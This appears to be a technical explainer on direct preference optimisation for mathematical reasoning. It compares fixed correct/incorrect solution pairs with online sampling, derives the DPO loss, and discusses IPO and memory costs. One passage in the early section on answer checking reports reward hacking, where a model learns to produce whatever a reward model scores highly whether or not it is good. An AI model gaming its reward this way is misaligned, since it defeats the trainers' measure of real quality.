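# Direct preference optimisation for reasoning: fixed pairs of correct and incorrect solutions compared with online sampling

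## Sampled solutions, answer checking, and the difference between offline and online training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and developers first used it mainly for chat models, with people or other language models judging which reply was better. In mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answer, researchers can make pairs without such judgements. They run a model several times on the same problem and pair a solution that reached the right answer with one that did not.

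In standard DPO, the researcher builds these preference pairs once, before training begins. Other methods sample new solutions from the model throughout training. Fixed pairs are simpler to use and require less computation, but as training proceeds, the model becomes less like the one that produced them. Experiments are needed to show how much this reduces accuracy and whether more frequent sampling can recover the loss.

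### Sampling and checking solutions

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*). If a solution has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its probability is about two in a hundred trillion. Because such products are tiny, researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of this solution is about −31.6. Training depends on how this figure changes and how it compares with the figure for the same solution under another model, rather than on the figure alone.

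A program samples a solution by picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities and appending it to the text until it picks an end marker. Several runs on one problem therefore give different solutions. A setting called temperature controls how different they are. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one.

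An answer checker then marks each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. The checker must be able to find the answer, so *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) required it in a fixed format, such as inside a box. The checker must also recognise different ways of writing the same number. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an open-source tool, Math-Verify, because it can recognise that 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer. The study removed proof problems from its training data because matching answers cannot show whether a proof is right. It also removed multiple-choice problems, which a model can get right without any useful reasoning.

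Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, pointed out that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. An answer checker passes these solutions, so a correct mark does not show that the reasoning is sound. The usual alternative is a reward model, a neural network trained to score responses, but the model being trained can learn to produce whatever scores well, whether or not it is good. The DeepSeek developers had seen this problem, called reward hacking, in large training runs, so they decided against reward models for reasoning tasks. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have required a lot of computing.

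### Benchmarks and pass@k

The experiments repeatedly use three sets of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, with about 1,000 held back for testing. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced a harder collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems. MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 problems from that collection's test set, first used in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder still and has 30 new problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) uses the 2026 AIME and MATH-500 as its test sets.

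Accuracy is the share of problems that a model solves with one solution each. On 30 problems, a single extra success adds more than three percentage points, so researchers usually sample many solutions per problem and average the results. Averaging removes some of the luck, but the score still depends on a small number of problems. Lanchantin and colleagues drew 50 solutions per problem and still reported standard errors of four to seven points on AMC23, another small contest set, compared with one to two points on MATH-500. Differences of two or three points on small sets are therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

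The average over many samples is also the model's average pass rate, the pass rate on a problem being the share of sampled solutions that are correct. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n solutions to a problem, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones:

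pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible selections of k solutions that contain no correct one. With two correct solutions out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which uses the observed pass rate, gives 67%. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimator is biased.

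Pass@1 is highest when a model reliably gives its best solution, while pass@k for large k benefits from variety. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Training can also raise one measure without raising the other.

### Imitation, PPO and GRPO

The simplest way to train on solutions is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of the tokens in solutions written by a person or another model. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the SFT objective as nearly the same as that of pre-training, except that the model learns to produce a desired output for a given prompt.

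Rejection fine-tuning applies the same objective to the model's own correct solutions. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training question from a model already trained with SFT. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or wrong calculations, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and trained on these together with the original data. The accuracy of LLaMA-7B rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, but LLaMA-33B did not improve. The larger model produced more correct solutions per question (88.7 against 53.3) but fewer distinct ones (2.78 against 5.25), and Yuan and colleagues attributed its lack of improvement mainly to this lower variety. Rejection fine-tuning also discards the incorrect solutions, which take just as much computation to generate, whereas DPO trains on both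 correct and incorrect solutions.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method, in which a model (the "policy") learns from rewards for its own output. PPO samples a response, scores it with a reward model or a checker, and compares the score with a prediction from a second network, the value network. If the score is higher than predicted, the update makes the tokens in the response more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. PPO also limits the size of the update by clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved too far in the favoured direction from its value at the time of sampling.

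The value network is a burden. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), it is typically about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train well because usually only the last token of a response receives a reward. That paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value network and samples a group of solutions to each problem instead. The group average takes the place of the prediction:

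score of a solution = its reward − average reward of the group

Suppose three of five solutions are correct, and correct solutions receive a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.6 gives each correct solution a score of +0.4 and each incorrect one −0.6. GRPO assigns each solution's score to every token in it, and uses PPO's clipping.

The original version also divides the score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this introduces a bias related to difficulty, because very easy and very hard problems have a small standard deviation and dividing by it can make training unstable. In a group of sixteen with one correct solution, for example, the division raises that solution's score from 0.94 to 3.9, whereas with eight correct solutions it raises each one's score only from 0.5 to 1. The Dr. GRPO variant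 omits the division, as do Lanchantin and colleagues.

If all the solutions in a group are correct, or all are incorrect, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DPO can't learn from such a problem either. Lanchantin and colleagues formed each pair by picking one correct and one incorrect solution at random, and skipped the problem if either kind was missing. Drawing more samples makes it much more likely that both kinds appear. On a problem with a pass rate of 10%, two samples include both a correct and an incorrect solution only 18% of the time, while sixteen samples do so about 81% of the time.

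When GRPO samples a group of two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, it raises the probability of the correct one and lowers that of the incorrect one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "essentially a DPO-style contrastive loss". The resemblance suggests that the more important difference between GRPO and DPO, as people ordinarily use them, may be where the solutions come from.

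### Offline or online, off-policy or on-policy

Offline and online describe when the training data are generated, and are easily confused with off-policy and on-policy, which describe what generated them. Training is offline if all the solutions existed before it began, and online if the current model generates new ones at every step. A solution is on-policy if the current model generated it, and off-policy if it came from anything else, including an older version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues separate the two distinctions in much the same way.

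Three ways of obtaining preference pairs show why both are necessary:

| Source of the pairs | When | What generated them |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model writes them before training | Offline | Off-policy throughout |
| The starting model samples them once | Offline | On-policy at the first step, off-policy afterwards |
| The current model samples new ones at each step | Online | On-policy throughout |

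Pairs from other models can be very different from anything the model being trained would produce. In one recipe used for the open model Olmo 3, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

Pairs from the starting model are a better match, at least initially. Before the first update, the model in training is identical to the model that generated the pairs, so the data are exactly on-policy. The first update changes the model's probabilities, so the fixed pairs now come from an older model. This mismatch is slight at first and grows with training. Sampling new solutions at every step avoids it, but requires generating text throughout training. Semi-online schemes instead sample from a copy of the model that is refreshed periodically.

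DPO is a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. It does not depend on how the samples were obtained, so it works with pairs from any of these sources. Lanchantin and colleagues count this as one of its advantages. They restricted GRPO, by contrast, to fresh samples from the current model, because they saw no clear theoretical justification for using it on older ones. Comparing ordinary offline DPO with online GRPO therefore changes both the loss and the data source, and a difference in accuracy could come from either.

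Published papers use these terms less consistently than the table does. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition in this field. It calls a method online if feedback arrives in real time, and so classes DPO as offline. In *DeepSeekMath*, offline sampling means sampling from the initial SFT model, a definition that doesn't cover pairs written by a stronger model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, describe even PPO as a kind of offline learning when its rewards come from a reward model, because that model was trained on a fixed set of preferences. An answer checker avoids this complication because it compares each new solution with the known answer.

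Even online training is often slightly off-policy. Tajwar and colleagues note that PPO can use one response for several updates, and only the first is strictly on-policy. The DeepSeek-R1 developers generated 8,192 solutions at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update for each, so the model had changed 15 times before it trained on the last batch. Clipping is partly meant to prevent harm from this delay between sampling and updating. In practice, it matters how much delay a method can tolerate.

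### From chat models to reasoning models

DPO spread because it was easy to use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that when the method appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open versions of the standard procedure, which trains a reward model on human preferences and then applies reinforcement learning. Most open chat models had been trained only with SFT. Researchers needed until about autumn 2023 to find suitable data and settings for DPO. The chat models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then showed that it worked, and many variants followed in 2024. Much of the data came from other models. UltraFeedback, an early and influential open dataset, consisted of synthetic preferences.

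*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, but still with a learned reward model, which its developers had trained on judgements of whether answers were correct. In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, the rewards for reasoning came only from rules that checked the answer and the format. The developers applied GRPO to a pre-trained model without any SFT, sampling 16 solutions per question, and the model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This showed how far answer checking could take a strong model, but not that online sampling beats fixed pairs, since the developers did not run DPO on the same model and problems. Others quickly built on the method. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists changes to the clipping, the normalisation and the selection of problems, among them Dr. GRPO and DAPO, which drops problems on which no sampled solution succeeds. Nearly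 all of these variants still take their reward from the final answer.

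## How DPO learns from a correct and an incorrect solution

DPO needs a set of preference pairs and a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss for human judgements, which are noisy because two people may rank the same two replies differently. The loss still works on pairs labelled by an answer checker, but the assumption of noisy judgements no longer holds, because the checker gives the same verdict every time.

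### Making the pairs

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Sample N solutions to each training problem.
2. Mark each solution with the answer checker.
3. Drop the problems on which all N solutions are correct or all are incorrect.
4. On each remaining problem, pair correct solutions with incorrect ones.

Step 3 can remove a lot of data. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped roughly half of the maths problems in each batch for this reason.

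Step 4 leaves the most room for choice. If c of the N solutions are correct, there are c × (N − c) possible pairs, so 30 samples with 12 correct ones could yield 216. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used ten pairs per problem. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They formed pairs by going through the lists of correct and incorrect solutions in parallel, restarting a list when it ran out, to use as many different solutions as possible. With three correct solutions and 27 incorrect ones, each correct solution appears in three or four pairs, and ten of the incorrect ones appear once. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round of training. To keep problems that the model never solved, Pang and colleagues also added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct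 ones. Pairs with a human-written solution are partly off-policy even before the first update.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explore*, sampled 100 solutions per problem and removed duplicates. They paired each correct solution with the incorrect one that would need the most edits to match it, and used each solution only once.

Pairing the same solutions differently can produce different models. The loss gives every pair equal weight, so a problem with ten pairs has ten times the influence of a problem with one, whatever their pass rates, which the pairs do not record. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a model cannot fit all the comparisons exactly, DPO produces a compromise in which each comparison counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data.

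### From a reward to a loss

The derivation begins with the objective of the older procedure, reinforcement learning with a reward model. For a single problem, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to solution y, πref(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward. The goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, πref)

Both terms are averages over solutions sampled from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y)/πref(y)]. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart, so β controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the trained model may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. With an answer checker,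 the first reason mostly no longer applies, but the second still does.

**Step 1: find the optimal policy.** Putting both terms into one average and dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation, of the average of

log[π(y) / (πref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for solutions with a high reward. These scaled values do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum,

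Z = sum over all y of πref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

makes them so. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution, minus log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, only the divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same. The optimal policy is therefore

πopt(y) = πref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This formula is of little direct use, because Z is a sum over every text the model could produce.

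**Step 2: solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log[πopt(y)/πref(y)] + β × log Z

The reward of a solution is thus β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model to the optimal one, plus a term that is the same for every solution to the problem.

**Step 3: insert the reward in a model of comparisons.** The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, links rewards to preferences. The probability that a judge prefers solution 1 to solution 2 is

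σ(r(1) − r(2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73% and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Both rewards contain the term β × log Z, where Z is the sum that nobody could compute. This term is the same for both solutions because they answer the same problem, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it.

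**Step 4: fit the model to the pairs.** Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training in the place of the optimal policy and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss for one pair:

margin = β × (log[π(chosen)/πref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/πref(rejected)])

loss = −log σ(margin)

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses β × log[π(y)/πref(y)] as the reward, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They also prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward can be written in this form after adding a constant to the rewards of all solutions to the same problem. That constant changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so using the implicit reward loses no generality.

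### What one update does

The gradient of the loss, which tells the optimiser how to change the parameters, is

−β × σ(−margin) × (gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected))

The optimiser steps in the opposite direction, so it tries to raise the log-probability of the chosen solution and lower that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) weights the pair. It is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model, with the current implicit rewards, gives to the wrong ranking. It approaches 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected solution and approaches 0 when they strongly favour the chosen one, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler method without the weight could make the model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper prints the weight with its sign reversed. The main text has it right,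 as does Lambert, who derives it line by line.)

A small example shows the size of these quantities. Let β be 0.1, and suppose that training changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows:

| | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 |
| After training | −38 | −44 |
| Change | +2 | −6 |

The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−6)) = 0.8. Before training it was 0, because the model and the reference model were identical. The loss falls from −log σ(0) = 0.693 to −log σ(0.8) = 0.371, and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.31. The smaller weight will make the next update on this pair weaker, other things being equal.

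The reference model made the incorrect solution about seven times as likely as the correct one, yet the pair started with a weight of 0.5, like every other pair, because DPO measures only changes from the reference model. After training, the correct solution is about 400 times as likely as the incorrect one. A positive margin does not guarantee that order. If the incorrect solution had started 20 units of log-probability ahead, the same relative shift of 8 would have left it 12 ahead. The loss can also fall while the correct solution becomes less likely, as happens in likelihood displacement. If the log-probability of the correct solution had fallen by 5 and that of the incorrect one by 13, the margin would still be 0.8.

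The example also shows that a larger β makes the updates on a pair fade sooner and leaves the model closer to the reference. A relative shift of 8 gives a margin of 0.8 if β is 0.1, but 4 if β is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.1 at a margin of about 2.2, which takes a shift of 22 if β is 0.1 but only 4.4 if β is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 on GSM8K and also settled on 0.1.

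### The optimal policy for a reward of 0 or 1

An answer checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, which makes the formula from step 1 easy to interpret. If β is 0.1, exp(r/β) is about 22,000 for a correct solution and 1 for an incorrect one. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct solution by 22,000 and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If p is the reference model's pass rate on a problem,

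new pass rate = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

A pass rate of 1% becomes about 99.6%, 0.01% becomes 69%, and one in a million becomes about 2%. The result is very sensitive to β. If β is 1, the factor is only 2.7, and a pass rate of 1% rises to 2.7%.

The formula multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning gains by the same factor as a sound one. If the reference model gives a solution zero probability, it stays at zero however high its reward, because the formula only multiplies the reference model's probability. Real language models seldom assign exactly zero, but they give many solutions probabilities so small that a factor of 22,000 makes no practical difference.

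This is the optimum of the objective, but other policies can also minimise the loss on a limited set of pairs. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate this with three possible responses. The reference model never gives the third, and the data consist of a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss is minimised whenever the second response has zero probability and the first does not. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time meets that condition, even though the original objective rules it out. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach by optimising a reward model fitted to the same data also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises this loss. Lanchantin and colleagues list a related drawback of DPO,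 the lack of a theorem showing how much a lower loss raises the expected reward.

### When the correct solution always wins

The derivation also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the judge sometimes prefers the worse response. Suppose a judge compared a correct solution (reward 1) with an incorrect one (reward 0) many times and chose the correct one 73% of the time. The margin that best fits these judgements is 1, the difference between the rewards. With enough such data on every solution, DPO would train the model towards the optimal policy described above.

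An answer checker prefers the correct solution 100% of the time. No finite difference in reward gives a probability of 100%, so a larger margin always fits the data better:

| Margin | Relative shift in log-probability (β = 0.1) | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The objective with rewards of 0 and 1 is maximised at a margin of 1. At that margin, the DPO loss still pushes the two solutions apart with more than a quarter of its maximum weight. The push weakens as the margin grows but never stops or reverses, so the best margin under the loss is infinite for any β. A larger β slows the model's departure from the reference but doesn't limit how far it eventually moves.

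Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always beats another, the optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model gives the loser zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is. They also prove that DPO and the older procedure share an optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but only if the best-fitting rewards are finite, which they are not when the pairs come from an answer checker.

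Human judgements often cause the same difficulty. If people prefer one reply 80% of the time but the dataset contains only one judgement of that pair, the dataset shows a 100% preference for one reply or the other. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the older procedure has less of this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the data and gives finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Online reinforcement learning with an answer checker avoids the problem more simply, because the checker gives only rewards of 0 or 1.

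Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues isolated this effect by training a policy with three possible actions on three comparisons that ranked the actions consistently. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put practically all the probability on the winning action at every penalty strength they tried. In this small problem, the policy had nothing else to learn and saw each comparison thousands of times, whereas a language model sees each pair only a few times and must fit many other pairs with the same parameters.

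An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that the problem need not do much harm in training runs of ordinary length. They trained a model to continue film reviews with a positive sentiment, and used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive text in each pair as the preferred one. These labels were as free of noise as an answer checker's. DPO still achieved a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO used the classifier's score as its reward. However, the continuations were short and the task involved no reasoning. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues tested standard DPO and their own variant, each from two starting points. In all four cases, the gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected solutions kept growing during training, as the theory predicts.

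### Early stopping and IPO

The simplest response is to stop training before the margins grow too large. The training loss keeps improving as the margins grow, so researchers decide when to stop by measuring accuracy on problems held out of training. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 updates per round and found the number of updates that gave the best accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems. They then trained again for that number of updates with the held-out problems included. Early stopping selects directly for accuracy and needs no change to the loss. However, it makes the final distance from the reference model depend on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as β, so the same β can lead to different distances in different runs.

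Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the margin a finite target. In Lambert's notation, the loss for one pair is

(shift − 1/(2β))²

where the shift is the margin divided by β, that is, the relative change in log-probability. If β is 0.1, the target is a shift of 5, or a margin of 0.5. In the worked example, the shift went from 0 to 8, so the IPO loss would have fallen from 25 to 0 on the way and then risen to 9. The next update would reduce the gap between the two solutions, whereas DPO would widen it further.

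The target comes from a different objective. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that IPO maximises the probability of beating a response drawn from the distribution that produced the data, again with a KL penalty. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot become infinite as a Bradley–Terry reward can. In the simplest case, two responses are equally likely in both the data and the reference model, and the first always beats the second. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the first wins three quarters of its comparisons and the second wins one quarter, a difference of one half. IPO's optimal policy then gives the first response 99.3% of the time if β is 0.1 and 62% if β is 1, while DPO's optimal policy gives it 100% of the time in both cases.

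*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for using the same target for every pair, because a margin of 0.5 is too large when one reply is only slightly better than the other and too small when it is far better. This criticism applies to graded preferences but is weaker for solutions judged by checking their answers. If two correct or two incorrect solutions count as a tie, a correct solution's chance of winning exceeds an incorrect one's by exactly one half, whatever the pass rate, so IPO's objective requires a uniform target.

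The same β has a different effect in the two methods. With β at 0.1, IPO's optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct solution over an incorrect one by about 148, which raises a pass rate of 1% to 60%. The optimum for rewards of 0 and 1 multiplies those odds by about 22,000, and IPO would need a β of 0.05 to match it. A comparison of the two losses at the same β is therefore partly a comparison of two penalty strengths.

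Conservative DPO, which Lambert lists alongside IPO, also sets a finite target, by assuming that some labels are wrong. If it assumes that 10% are wrong, the best margin is about 2.2. When the labels come from a reliable checker, this assumption understates the checker's accuracy purely to restrain the model.

All these finite targets apply to the difference between the two solutions, not to either one's distance from the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this objection to IPO. A target shift of 5 is met if the correct solution gains 2 and the incorrect one loses 3, but also if they lose 20 and 25 respectively, which moves nearly all their probability to other texts. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum only if the data cover every response that the reference model can give, and show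 that there can otherwise be infinitely many. Their tests, with three and four actions, are too small to show how much this matters for a language model, which can produce far more solutions to a problem than the 30 or 100 in its training data.

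## Memory, computing cost and ease of use

Much of DPO's appeal is practical. It uses far less memory than PPO, but the saving over GRPO is much smaller because GRPO also needs no value network and, when an answer checker scores the solutions, no reward model.

### Memory for a model with 7 billion parameters

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a network. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, each parameter being trained takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory: 2 for the value the network computes with, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the value, and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 112 GB to train but 14 GB to run.

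The table gives the totals in gigabytes if every network has this size:

| | DPO | GRPO with answer checker | PPO with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Value network, also in training | – | – | 112 |
| Reference model | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Reward model | – | – | 14 |
| Copy of the model for generation | – | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 126 | 140 | 266 |

DPO takes less than half as much memory as PPO, mainly because it has no value network. Replacing PPO's reward model with an answer checker would save only 14 GB. DPO takes 126 GB, which is 14 GB, or a tenth, less than GRPO, because GRPO also needs a copy of the model to generate new solutions. This difference disappears if GRPO's loss has no KL penalty, because GRPO then needs no reference model.

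DPO can also train without keeping the reference model in memory. Neither the reference model nor the pairs change during offline training, so a program can compute all the reference log-probabilities in advance and then unload the model. For 60,000 pairs, this means storing only 120,000 numbers, which take less than a megabyte. This reduces DPO's memory use to 112 GB. TRL, an open-source training library, includes the option but leaves it off by default, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. The option does not work if the reference model changes during training, and it cannot be combined with Liger Kernel, a set of memory-saving routines. Online DPO cannot compute these numbers before training, because the solutions do not exist yet.

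Software can reduce these totals by moving idle networks to the computer's ordinary memory, but this takes extra time. Without such measures, two GPUs with 80 GB each could hold everything in the DPO or GRPO column, while PPO would need four.

### Long solutions and small adapters

The table leaves out memory that grows with the length of the text. Calculating gradients requires the intermediate results for every token, but most software saves memory by keeping only some of them and recalculating the rest. A typical model of this size has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer. Storing just those numbers takes about 0.26 MB per token, or 0.08 GB for a solution of 300 tokens and 8.4 GB for one of 32,000. A DPO pair contains two solutions.

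According to Lanchantin and colleagues, one advantage of DPO is that a training step needs only two solutions per problem, whereas GRPO needs a whole group. The advantage is smaller if memory is the only concern, because GRPO's scores are known before the update, so it can process the solutions one at a time and add up their gradients. In DPO, the weight on a pair depends on both solutions, so the simplest implementation holds both in memory at once.

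Generation also needs memory that grows with the length of the solution. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the engine stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, these take about 0.13 MB per token, or 4.2 GB for a solution of 32,000 tokens. Generating sixteen such solutions at once takes 67 GB, more than four times as much as the model's weights. Offline training also needs this memory to generate its solutions, but it does so before training starts, so the same GPUs can be used for both steps.

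Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the memory needed more than the choice of method does. It freezes the model and trains small additions to its weight matrices, called adapters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million parameters, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices with 131,000 parameters in total, less than 1% as many. Adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model might have 40 million parameters, which take 0.6 GB to train at 16 bytes each. The frozen model adds 14 GB.

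LoRA also removes the need to load a separate reference model. The frozen model without its adapters serves as the reference, and TRL uses it automatically, according to Mintlify's *peft integration*, a guide to the library. This causes a problem if the SFT stage also used LoRA, because the frozen model is then the one from before SFT. Users can either load two copies of the model, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes as "very inefficient", or merge the SFT adapter into the model and train a new adapter on top.

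DPO with LoRA thus takes less than 15 GB, not counting the memory that depends on length. GRPO takes about 29 GB if the generation engine keeps its own copy of the model. PPO, with separate copies for the value network, reward model and generation, takes about 57 GB, so DPO's advantage over PPO falls from 140 GB to a little over 40 GB. LoRA does little to reduce the memory for intermediate results, so with long solutions these can need more memory than the model.

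### Time spent on generation

Memory determines which hardware can run a method, but offline and online training often differ more in time than in memory. A model generates a solution one token at a time, whereas in training it processes all the tokens of a finished solution in parallel. An online method has to wait for generation at every step, or at least coordinate generation with training.

*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why offline generation is faster even for the same number of solutions. Online systems must frequently send new weights to the generation engine and may have to wait for the longest solution in a batch before training. Offline, each machine works independently and starts a new problem as soon as it finishes one.

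Generation still takes a lot of computing. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. If a researcher samples eight solutions of equal length and trains on one pair, generation takes 8 × 2 = 16 operations per parameter for each token position. Training takes 2 × 6 = 12, and the reference model adds 2 × 2 = 4, which also makes 16. One pass of DPO therefore requires about as much arithmetic as making the pairs, but generation usually takes longer because it uses GPUs less efficiently. In this example, a comparison that counts only DPO's training time leaves out half the arithmetic. A full comparison should also include the computing used to check solutions, if another language model does it, and to generate any solutions that came from a stronger model.

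Offline training saves the most computation when researchers reuse the same solutions. Ten runs with different learning rates need one round of generation offline but ten rounds online. In *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, Verma and Ravindran (2026) report 2.2 GPU-hours for offline DPO and 26.6 to 52.2 for GRPO on one 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. They did not fully optimise GRPO.

### PCL-Reasoner-V1.5

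Lu and colleagues argue that offline training can compete with online training on hard mathematics, where solutions are very long. They first trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on 666,000 solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528.

For the second stage, Lu and colleagues selected 6,068 difficult problems on which DeepSeek-R1-0528 had needed at least 32,000 tokens on average and had failed at least once. The SFT model generated eight solutions to each problem, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the final answers with the known ones. Lu and colleagues dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. To keep the model from learning to prefer length, they also dropped correct solutions longer than 48,000 tokens. This left 14,512 correct and 15,703 incorrect solutions, which they used for 800 updates with 128 solutions each, or about 3.4 passes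 through the data.

The loss is not DPO. For each solution it is

loss = −R × p, where p = exp(log π(y) / length of y)

R is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Training raises the average token probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones. The loss uses neither pairs nor a reference model, so nothing in it keeps the model near its starting point, but in practice the low learning rate and limited number of updates restrict how far it moves. Leaving out the reference model saves 64 GB of memory at this size, but the model in training still takes 512 GB at the same 16 bytes per parameter. Lu and colleagues used 64 Huawei processors.

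| | After SFT | After offline training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| AIME 2025, accuracy | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| AIME 2024, average tokens per solution | 22,535 | 30,560 |
| AIME 2025, average tokens per solution | 25,993 | 39,835 |

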